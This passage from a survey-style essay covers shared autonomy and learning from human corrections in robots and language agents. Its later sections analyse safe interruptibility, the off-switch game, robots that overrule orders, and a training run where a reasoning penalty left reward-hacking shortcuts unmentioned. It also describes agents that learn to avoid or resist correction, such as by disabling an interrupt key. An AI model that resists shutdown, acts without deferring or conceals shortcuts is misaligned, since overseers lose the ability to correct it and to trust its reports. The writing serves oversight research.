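Hindsight optimisation needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer towards them. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) removes both requirements. Its network receives the robot's sensor readings and the person's command, and learns from experience how much reward each action is likely to bring. Part of the reward covers things that everyone wants, such as not crashing. The rest comes from the person, whose only feedback may be to indicate at the end whether the attempt succeeded.

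The machine discards every action whose value is below a threshold and takes whichever remaining action is closest to the person's command. Suppose a pilot steers straight ahead, which has a value of 2, while turning slightly left has a value of 8 and turning sharply left has a value of 9. With a threshold of 7, the machine turns slightly left, because that is closer to the pilot's command than turning sharply left. With a threshold of 1, it goes straight ahead.

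The person also steers better when the machine stays close to their command because, as Kelly and colleagues argued for HG-DAgger, people need to see the machine respond to them.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander and four flying a real quadrotor drone. The person and machine together did better than either alone. A larger study, *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), also trained an assistant with reinforcement learning. Twenty-eight people had to land a drone on one of nine platforms in conditions that made depth hard to judge. They succeeded in 51.4% of attempts alone and 98.2% with the assistant, which had to infer their intended platform from their steering. They also found the task less demanding with help.

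### Wrong goals and lost control

If someone wants to do a task that the robot has never encountered, any of these robots may steer them towards a familiar one. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) propose that the robot check whether any goal it knows explains the person's commands. If none does, it gives back control, watches the person do the task and learns the new goal. Bobu and colleagues used the same principle in a robot that learned less from pushes that none of its features explained.

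People can also work around bad help. In Aronson and Short's (2024) study in a public space, participants managed to pick up a cup even though the robot's assistance directed them towards the wrong goals. But this makes people's commands harder to interpret. A person who steers hard to the right may only be cancelling out an unwanted pull to the left, but Javdani and colleagues' method assumes that people steer as if the robot weren't helping.

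People may also dislike help towards the right goal. On the easy tasks in Dragan and Srinivasa's study, some participants preferred the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. In a follow-up journal paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the amount of help should depend on the situation and the user. When Guo and colleagues collected CowCorpus, they found similar differences among users of web agents.

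Song and colleagues measured the trade-off with 17 first-time users. Participants had seven minutes to complete five household tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. With Assistron, they gave spoken instructions and used the joystick mainly when the robot was about to grasp or release something.

| | Joystick alone | Assistron | VLA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the tasks completed | 96.3% | 91.3% | 13.7% |
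| Average time | 305.9 s | 324.5 s | Ran out of time |

Assistron needed input for only 56.5% of the session. Participants found it easier and less tiring than the joystick, and rated it as quicker, although it took slightly longer. They also trusted it less, and Song and colleagues conclude that the convenience took away some of people's sense of direct control.

None of those participants had a motor impairment, and people who depend on such a robot may value effort and control differently. According to *SARI* (2022), disabled adults who operate assistive robots said in surveys that they preferred shared autonomy to both full automation and steering the robot alone.

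Many studies would not detect a loss of control. Hagenow and colleagues examined 195 papers on shared control published between 2020 and 2024 in three leading robotics venues. The most common measure was the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers effort, frustration and similar burdens but not the feeling of being in control. In 41 of the papers, fewer than two people tried the system. The rest had a median of ten participants, too few to show much about how preferences vary. Averaging also remains common despite its known weakness; 32 of the papers used it, compared with 20 that used reinforcement learning.

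### Learning from blended corrections

Shared autonomy can also be a way to teach a robot that will later work alone. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts HG-DAgger for this purpose. The person still decides when to step in, but the robot then carries out a weighted average of the person's command and its own, rather than giving up control entirely.

The system gives the robot's command more weight when it points in a similar direction to the person's command and when the situation resembles the robot's training data, and less weight when the person pushes the controller harder. It calculates separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a person can correct the height of the gripper while the robot controls its angle.

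When the commands agree and the robot's confidence is 0.9, the robot's weight depends on how hard the person pushes. It settles at about 0.84 if the person pushes at a fifth of full strength and falls almost to zero if the person pushes at full strength. The weight is also close to zero when the commands are at right angles or opposed, which prevents the robot from averaging a left turn with a right turn.

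Smith and colleagues compared the two methods over five rounds of correction and retraining. The table shows how often the robot then succeeded without help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds into a bag, real robot | 15% | 50% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard, real robot | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee, simulated | 19% | 27% |
| Putting food in a microwave to thaw, simulated | 5% | 12% |
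| Moving an object to a cabinet, simulated | about 90% | about 90% |

The real-robot figures come from 20 attempts each, so the almond result is ten successes against three. Two of the paper's authors gave the corrections. They stepped in for about as long with either method, so the difference probably comes from the blending. Takeovers tend to produce a jolt at the start and end. With BlenDAgger, these transitions were 57% smoother, and the movements during corrections were 14% closer to those in the robot's existing training data.

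The choice of weights mattered less for learning than for control. After three rounds on the coffee task, the robot succeeded in 27% of attempts with the full formula, 15% with a fixed weight of one half, and 5% with HG-DAgger. But the robot took 1.15 seconds to start moving roughly as the person commanded with the fixed weight, and 0.20 seconds with the full formula.

Smith and colleagues also tried having the robot carry out the blended movement but training it only on the person's part. The robot-hand system described earlier treats its two-second handovers the same way. With this training, the robot's success rate was 23% after three rounds, and it learned more slowly in the first two. The robot may learn better from the blended movement because that movement is closer to what it already does.

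Fourteen people with little or no experience of robots then tried both methods on the two real tasks. They finished faster and spent less time intervening with BlenDAgger, but did not find it smoother or less demanding. The robot learned less from their corrections than from the experts'. BlenDAgger did better than HG-DAgger in three of the four comparisons. On the almond task, training on the novices' HG-DAgger takeovers reduced the robot's success rate to zero.

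### What a person and a language agent can share

A robot can carry out a weighted average of two commands, with 70% of the weight on one and 30% on the other, but a language agent can't combine two edits this way. If the agent tries to delete the configuration directory and the programmer wants to keep it, deleting half the files satisfies neither. Software can average two language models' probabilities for the next token, but a person provides only the words they type, not probabilities.

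A person and a language agent therefore have to share a task in other ways:

| Form of sharing | In the repository | A likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating turns | The programmer restores a file, then lets the agent continue. | The agent does not notice what changed. |
| Proposing and authorising | The agent asks before it deletes the directory. | The programmer approves without checking. |
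| Dividing the task | The programmer handles the deployment files and the agent handles the rest. | The two parts depend on each other. |
| Editing together | Both work on the same files at the same time. | Their changes conflict. |

Roboticists call alternating turns traded control, and Hagenow and colleagues found it in 12 of their 195 papers. Editing together is closest to shared autonomy and can fail in a way similar to averaging. Suppose the agent deletes a function after checking that nothing uses it, while the programmer adds a line that uses it in another file. Either change would work alone. Because the changes are in different files, version-control software can combine them without reporting a conflict, but the combined program breaks. Running the tests on the combined version could catch this, just as Javdani and colleagues evaluate the combined effect of the two commands.

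Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) tested several of these forms together in *Collaborative Gym*. A person and a language agent shared a workspace where either could act, send a message or wait, without taking strict turns. Together they planned trips, analysed tables of data and wrote summaries of related research. Real users preferred the collaborative agent's work to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research summaries. These figures include only sessions that produced a finished result, so they may overstate the benefit.

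Microsoft's Magentic-UI (2025), a web agent, lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. Help from a simulated user raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 51.9% on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. The simulated user had extra information about how to solve the tasks, so the improvement shows the value of that information more than of any particular way of sharing control. Both experiments used older models, and newer ones may need less help.

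### A model of proposing and authorising

When one side proposes and the other decides, the value of a proposal depends on whether the other will accept it. In *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) divide each decision into three stages: one side proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the system then determines what happens. They distinguish advice, where the person carries out an accepted proposal, from authorisation, where the machine does. In both cases, if the person rejects the proposal, they choose an action themselves.

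In their example, a person and a robot have a choice of three bridges. The person, who gives little weight to later rewards, would choose a safe bridge worth 16.6. The robot would choose one worth 120. The remaining bridge leads to the largest reward but is much harder for the robot to cross than for the person. If the robot recommends it and the person agrees to cross, the result is worth 132. If ρ is the probability that the person agrees, the advice is worth

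ρ × 132 + (1 − ρ) × 16.6

This is more than 120 only if ρ is at least 0.90. The calculation gives later rewards less weight after a rejection than after an acceptance, but weighting them equally lowers the threshold only to 0.89. So even excellent advice can be worth less than letting the robot act alone if the person is likely to ignore it.

Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model in a simulated grid world. At one bridge, the robot advised an attentive person to cross because they were likely to accept the advice. When the person's attention was low, the robot did better to recommend a different direction.

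The experiment simulated people with formulas that generally made them more likely to accept good advice when they paid more attention. Real people can become more accepting when they pay less attention, as seems to have happened when Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions. A coding agent that relied on this model would need to know how its own users behave when they stop paying attention, and to treat a hasty approval differently from a considered one.

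### Ideas that still need testing on language agents

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that developers of language agents have neglected earlier research on when to transfer control. Some of that research provides explicit rules for weighing the quality of each side's decisions against the drawbacks of waiting and coordinating. Suppose an agent is managing someone's calendar and can't reach them. Asking again may be pointless, and waiting may mean missing the last chance to reschedule. The older rules account for such delays, whereas a simple permission prompt just waits for an answer.

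Mirsky and colleagues propose that similar rules should decide when a language agent acts, asks for information, seeks permission or returns control. The choice would have to depend on whether an action is reversible, how uncertain its result is and whether the person is available. Users could set limits in advance, such as letting the agent move routine appointments but not cancel important meetings. The agent's software would also record who is responsible for each part of the task, so that if one part fails, the agent or the person knows that someone has to deal with it.

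The paper tests none of these proposals. Mirsky and colleagues warn that guarantees proved for a formal model may not hold if the agent misunderstands what someone writes or a tool has an unexpected effect.

Hindsight optimisation suggests another experiment. If an agent isn't sure whether "tidy the repository" includes the configuration directory, it could start with work that is useful under either interpretation, such as making names consistent in the rest of the project, and postpone the question without holding up the task. Javdani and colleagues didn't need questions because their users were always steering. But a programmer who is away provides no new information, so once only the configuration directory is left, the agent has to ask or leave those files alone.

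## What if the correction is poor, or the learner is better than the person correcting it?

Asking a person helps only if the person gives a good answer. People who take over a robot may hesitate, steer badly or make new mistakes. A learner trained by imitation copies the clumsy corrections along with the skilful ones. It can easily end up worse than its teacher and will rarely be much better.

*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) measured this limit on three simulated robots that hop, walk or run. Programs with about 20%, 50% or 100% of the best program's skill stood in for the human correctors. The table gives the learners' average scores across the three robots, where a reference expert scores 100.

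| Corrector's skill | DAgger | RLIF | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 17 | 75 | 97 |
| About 50% | 30 | 59 | 97 |
| About 100% | 60 | 57 | 105 |

DAgger scores higher when the corrector is more skilled. The corrector's skill hardly affects AGSA, the researchers' own method, because the robot never trains on the corrector's movements. A separate network decides when to hand control to the person. After each handover, the person says whether it was needed and whether it went better than the last one, and these answers train the network. As in RLIF, the robot receives a penalty for the step before each handover.

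Xue and colleagues assume that people compare attempts more accurately than they steer. Their simulated correctors did, because their judgements came from the task's true reward or from estimates of how well each action would turn out. The researchers also tested real students who did not know the driving simulator, and added random delays to the controls. The car trained with AGSA then succeeded in 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF. It also had more collisions and departures from the road per drive, perhaps because it drove farther.

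### Clumsy takeovers

Takeovers are especially difficult with a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and steers the robot's body and hands by moving their own. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the robot pauses while the operator copies its pose as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then tend to pull the robot's hand back, hesitate or carry on from a position that is about to fail. They can't feel what the robot is touching, and its joints don't move quite like theirs.

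Copying these takeovers with HG-DAgger made the robot worse at both test tasks than it had been after learning from demonstrations alone. It often moved hesitantly, as its operators had.

ROVE instead learns a value for each situation, the total reward the robot can expect from that point on. The robot loses 1 point at every time step and 500 points if it fails. The researchers also subtract 500 points when the operator finishes adapting and begins to make steady progress, so the clumsy start of a takeover counts as part of the robot's failure but the recovery that follows does not.

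The value estimates are deliberately optimistic. Suppose the robot has missed part of a whiteboard it is erasing, and the data contain one recovery that took 100 steps and a clumsy one that took 300. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −200. ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that are better than the current estimate. If the weights were 0.9 for better outcomes and 0.1 for worse ones, the estimate V would settle where

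0.9 × (−100 − V) + 0.1 × (−300 − V) = 0

which gives V = −120, much closer to the good recovery. The system then scores each short sequence of actions by its advantage:

advantage = reward during the next 16 steps + value afterwards − value before

If the operator hesitates for 16 steps and the value stays at −120, the advantage is −16. If the operator makes enough progress in those steps to raise the value to −80, the advantage is +24. The training process labels roughly the best 30% of sequences as positive and the rest as negative. The policy learns from both, and when the robot works, the software steers it towards the positive kind.

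Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 attempts per figure) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (30 attempts per figure). The method still depends on marking the end of the clumsy phase in a sensible place. In one version of the whiteboard task, moving the 500-point penalty back to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%.

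### Following people only where they agree

A correction can also be reliable in one respect and erratic in another. Someone plugging in a phone charger with a remote-controlled robot arm may move one joint the same way every time but another differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to decide how closely the robot should follow people's corrections.

A VLA, which stays unchanged, proposes a short sequence of movements. A correction model then predicts how a person would alter the proposal and, for each dimension of the movement, how much people's alterations vary. Finally, a small policy adjusts the proposal. Reinforcement learning pushes this policy towards whatever completes the task, subject to a limit on

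deviation = average of (robot's movement − predicted correction)² / σ²

where the average runs over all the dimensions and σ is the predicted spread of human corrections in each one. In the phone-charging task, the spread was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one. Because the formula squares σ, the same departure from the predicted correction counts about nine times as much for the consistent joint. Where people vary, the robot is freer to find its own solution.

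Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods for improving the same VLA. RLT also uses reinforcement learning and human takeovers, but it trains its policy on the corrections without separating the reliable parts from the erratic ones. DSRL searches for better starting points for the random process that generates the VLA's movements, and does not use corrections. All the methods had the same amount of practice, and each success rate comes from 60 attempts.

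| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl, simulated | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

For the charger and the cloth, the figures cover only the final, precise part of the task. RLT also reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much practice, so part of BEE's advantage is speed. Training with DAgger, which copies the operator's corrections, cut the robot's success on the charger from 90.0% to 63.3%. A different team saw the same effect on the humanoid.

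The separate limits for each dimension mattered most on the hardest task. A version with one limit for the whole movement did as well as BEE on the charger but much worse on the snack packet. The predictions of how much people vary are less reliable in situations where people have made few corrections.

### How robots pass their teachers

BEE could improve on its operators because it also received a reward when the charger went into the socket. Two earlier systems show how much a reward like this adds to corrections.

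Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, an operator spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure. These are used to train a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The robot then practises, earning a reward only when the classifier detects success, while the operator takes over if it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

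HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt on tasks that included fitting computer parts, assembling shelves and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. Imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%. For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger with a matching number of attempts and takeovers. On two tasks where takeovers were impractical, the imitation method learned only from demonstrations.

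The robots also became faster than the imitators, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. A robot that copies a slow operator stays slow, but reinforcement learning favours quick solutions because rewards count for less the later they arrive. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and success after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

The reward alone was not enough. Without human help, the robot never succeeded at the three tasks tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it fitted a memory card in 48% of attempts and never assembled a car dashboard. Takeovers brought the robot to situations where it could succeed, and the reward then determined which actions it kept. Longer tasks are harder. When Zhao and colleagues tried HIL-SERL on two of their tasks with only tens of attempts, it never succeeded, because it had to learn the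 whole task from scratch instead of starting from a VLA.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to a VLA that could already do the job. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method RECAP. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action that leads to faster progress than expected gets the label "positive". The policy trains on all the data with these labels, and the robot then works with the label set to "positive".

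RECAP gives every human correction a positive label because it assumes that experts always correct well. ROVE dropped this assumption and had a higher average success rate than its researchers' own version of RECAP. But Amin and colleagues do not expect corrections to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the task, even experts are inconsistent, and an operator can't easily correct a robot that is only a little slow.

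Practice with RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Some of the improvement required no corrections. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of unassisted practice raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, also without takeovers, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts.

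All these systems have a measure of success that does not depend on how well the teacher can do the task, though the teacher may still have to see whether it is done. In three of BEE's four tasks, the operator pressed a button when the robot had finished. Someone who struggles to plug in a charger by remote control can still see whether it is in the socket. RLIF relied on a similar difference between judging and acting.

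### Tests as a measure of success

A coding agent has something similar when the project has good tests. It can try several repairs and keep one that passes, even one its user would never have thought of. The tests can also check a person's correction. If the agent's version passes and the programmer's edit makes a test fail, the agent has a reason not to copy the edit. This would be similar to how ROVE evaluates a takeover by what it leads to, though ROVE covers only robots.

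But the agent that deletes the configuration directory still passes every test, so a learner that gave the tests more weight than the programmer's correction would treat restoring the directory as unnecessary. Tests, like HIL-SERL's classifier, also provide little training signal when the learner rarely succeeds. Reinforcement learning on final results barely improved the small coding models that Li and colleagues trained.

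Suppose the programmer asks the agent for a 40-page report on which deployment system the company should adopt. The agent recommends one, and the programmer replaces it with a more familiar product. The log looks the same whether the edit fixed a mistake or introduced one. A year later, the company may know how well its chosen product works, but it still will not know how the one the agent recommended would have performed.

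### Can people correct models that outperform them?

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked alone, and the rest could use one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On tasks that involved analysis and writing, people working alone averaged 3.52.

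People scored about 4.3 whether they used weaker models, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, or the strongest models, which scored about 5 to 6 alone. Participants could double their pay by earning a grade of 5 or more, so submitting a strong model's answer unchanged would often have earned them more.

Merali concludes that people improved weak answers and made strong ones worse. But the experiment did not ask participants to correct a finished answer. They may have asked the models for less than the researchers did, or used only part of what they received. The expert graders could recognise the better work, so these tasks had a usable measure of quality, which the participants either lacked or didn't apply.

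People also do worse than a strong model when they only have to decide whether to follow its advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, even with information about the model's accuracy and confidence. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that working with an AI tends to help when people are better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI is better.

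The opposite error is to accept a model's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because its model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Participants who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Even when they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

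A person who is less accurate overall can still catch some of a model's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three people with a model on judgements about AI safety. The people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, but they tended to make different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right about 78% of the time. Always choosing correctly between the model and a second model would have given only 74.9%. People were particularly useful on questions about deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But knowing which answer to believe requires a way to measure success, which overseers don't have.

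Researchers are trying to build a substitute called scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its central finding in its title and also warns that advanced models may learn to exploit the judges' biases.

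Another approach, in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), uses experts who can't answer a question but can rule out a wrong answer. Suppose each question has five options, and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the four wrong ones. If a model answers wrongly, the expert has a one-in-four chance of ruling out its answer. So if experts rule out the model's answer on 5% of questions, the model is wrong on about 20%. The method measures a model's overall accuracy but doesn't tell a user which of its answers to correct.

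These methods remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. It also reports no known research on how people could oversee very large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments produced by automated research.

### A corrector who cannot recognise success

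An agent can be better at a task than its user and still be wrong about some things. The programmer knows that the deployment system reads the configuration directory, and a more skilful agent still needs that fact. Users are also the authority on what they want. A learner should give more weight to a correction that supplies a fact or a preference than to one that only replaces the agent's judgement with the user's. In the edited report, it would help to know whether the programmer changed the recommendation because the company already has a contract with the other supplier or because that supplier's name was familiar.

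Robotics offers little help when the learner is better than the person correcting it. The operators in these studies were sometimes clumsy, slow or inconsistent, but they could all tell whether the robot had succeeded, for example in putting bread in a toaster. Even AGSA, which is designed for people who steer badly, assumes that their judgment is good. That assumption can fail for language agents, as it did when Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

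BEE's rule of following people where they agree would be risky if they shared a mistake. If most users replaced a sound recommendation with the same familiar product, their corrections would be highly consistent, so the rule would hold the agent most tightly to their shared mistake. A robot that followed a shared mistake would fail to plug in the charger, and the operator would not press the button to mark a success, but a user who shared the agent's mistake would approve its report.

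## Can learning from corrections make a system avoid or resist them?

Suppose programmers keep interrupting a coding agent when it deletes files they need, and its developer trains it on those interruptions. A month later, they interrupt it half as often. This could have happened in three ways:

- The agent now checks which programs read a file before deleting it, so there is less to correct.
- The agent avoids the situations in which people correct it. For example, it leaves every directory alone, including those that need tidying.
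- The agent acts to stop people from correcting it, for example by disabling the interrupt key.

The developer can't tell from the interruption rate which of these has happened. A machine can learn to avoid or resist being stopped without fearing it. If training favours high reward and stops reduce the reward, avoiding or preventing stops will score well.

### Whether a stop biases what the robot learns

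*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. A shutdown earns nothing, so working outside earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner still wanted the boxes carried in and did not object to the robot's work.

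Orseau and Armstrong want a robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, which they call safe interruptibility. They first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. Pressing a button makes the robot's software choose a different action, such as stopping or going inside. The robot's learning rule determines whether interruptions bias its later choices.

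Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard forms of reinforcement learning. Both estimate how valuable each action is in each situation, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

When an interruption forces the robot's next action, Sarsa includes that action in its target, so it learns lower values for places where people often interrupt the robot. Q-learning's target uses the available action with the highest estimated value, even if the robot was forced to take a different one.

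An example from Orseau and Armstrong shows how Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruptions. A robot can get a reward of 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it. Its other option gives 1 per step without interruptions, but requires regular visits to a place where, at least half the time, an interruption forces it to take an action with no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first option is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The second is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 with them. Q-learning chooses the second option because it estimates value as if there were no interruptions, whereas Sarsa counts them and avoids it. To fix this, Sarsa's update after an interruption can use the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

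The proof requires the robot to keep exploring, so at first it has to ignore some interruptions, which few people would accept from a robot holding coffee over a laptop. Under one schedule that the proof allows, it would ignore one button press in ten after 100 visits to a situation and one in a hundred after 10,000.

Safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward already describes the task correctly, so the robot has nothing to learn from being stopped. RLIF instead learns only from interventions. Q-learning would not keep an RLIF robot from learning to avoid interventions, because the penalty for an intervention is part of the reward. The simulated lander learned never to land because of such a penalty.

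Neither assumption is right for every stop. The mug owner's shutdowns should affect what the robot prefers to do, but the warehouse owner's should not, so a developer would need to separate the two kinds of shutdown before training on them.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. These methods include GRPO and similar ways of training language models. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that simply discarding interrupted attempts instead can introduce a bias of its own. Cursor had a comparable problem when it discarded invalid tool calls and its Composer agent learned to make them on hard tasks.

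### When it pays to let a person decide

A safely interruptible robot learns as if interruptions did not exist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

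Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices are worth:

acting without asking = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

deferring to a perfect judge = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because the person allows the action only when it is good. The robot doesn't know whether the action is good, so it learns this from the person's decision.

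If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

This falls below 0 when e is more than about 43%. Beyond that point, the robot should switch itself off. If it were more confident that the action was good, it would do something more worrying:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting without asking | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying | Best choice above that rate |
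|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switch itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Act without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Act without asking |

A robot that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. This is sensible if the robot is right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is certain and wrong will ignore someone who could have corrected it, for the same reason.

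The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. In the 60% example, deferring beats acting without asking by

8 × (share of bad actions the person stops) − 6 × (share of good actions the person stops)

Someone who approves everything stops no good actions and no bad ones, so the robot gains nothing by going around them. If the person approved every good action but caught only 13.6% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, deferring would be worth about −0.9. That is better than acting without asking but worse than switching off. This robot has a reason to avoid asking only if the person often stops good actions.

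Making a robot as uncertain as possible would leave it unable to choose useful actions, so designers can't solve the problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what it really doesn't know. Their game covers only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out elsewhere whether the action was good, it might have a reason to disable the switch first and investigate afterwards.

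Losey and colleagues' robot comes close to meeting the game's conditions because it treats a push as evidence about the person's objective. A robot trained only to minimise interventions does not meet them. It treats each intervention as a penalty, so the off-switch argument gives it no reason to leave the switch alone.

### Obedience with the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who knows the objective but sometimes gives a poor order. One robot follows every order, while another uses the orders to estimate the weights in the person's objective and then takes the action that scores best under that estimate.

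If the second robot has an accurate model of the person, it can do at least as well as the obedient one. It can do better whenever the person is imperfect, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it eventually follows an order only when the order is the best choice. Milli and colleagues give an example where this would be welcome. A car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

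A robot that learns from corrections may still resist them if its model of human wishes is wrong. Suppose a robot assumes that its owner wants a mug carried either as fast or as slowly as possible. If the owner orders a medium speed, the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrules it, because medium speed isn't the best choice under either assumption. Milli and colleagues prove that this kind of robot never follows an order that isn't the best choice under any preference in its model, even if it is the first order the robot receives.

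In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person, robots whose models left out some of those features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than the fully obedient robot. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

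A wrong model would also undermine a robot's reason to defer in the off-switch game. If the robot is 99% confident that its action is good when it should be 60% confident, it will stop deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time, even though deferring would be worth 5.3 on average and acting without asking would be worth −2.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A robot with the right features and a suitable method of estimating the weights should nearly always have chosen to obey. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

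The test may be less useful for a language agent, which can think of a reason for almost any order. It could wrongly conclude that a programmer wants to keep the configuration directory only out of habit. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience until the robots have better models. Here, obeying would leave the programmer with a few unnecessary files, while disobeying could break the nightly deployment.

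### Penalising what a model writes

Language models have provided some evidence that training against a fault can change how visible it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

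| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the silence. But this was a single small run, and the figures don't show that the model intended to hide anything. Training made some kinds of text less likely, and that alone could explain the silence.

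Like the lander, the model reduced its penalty without doing what its designers wanted. The change also removed some of the evidence a supervisor would need. A programmer who reads "nothing seems to use these files, so I'll delete them" can object. If training removes that sentence but the model still deletes files that seem unused, the programmer will interrupt it later next time, or not at all.

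Google's run doesn't test safe interruptibility, because nobody stopped the model partway through a task. It doesn't test the off-switch game either, because the model wasn't given a choice between deferring to a person and acting alone.

### Siding with the grader

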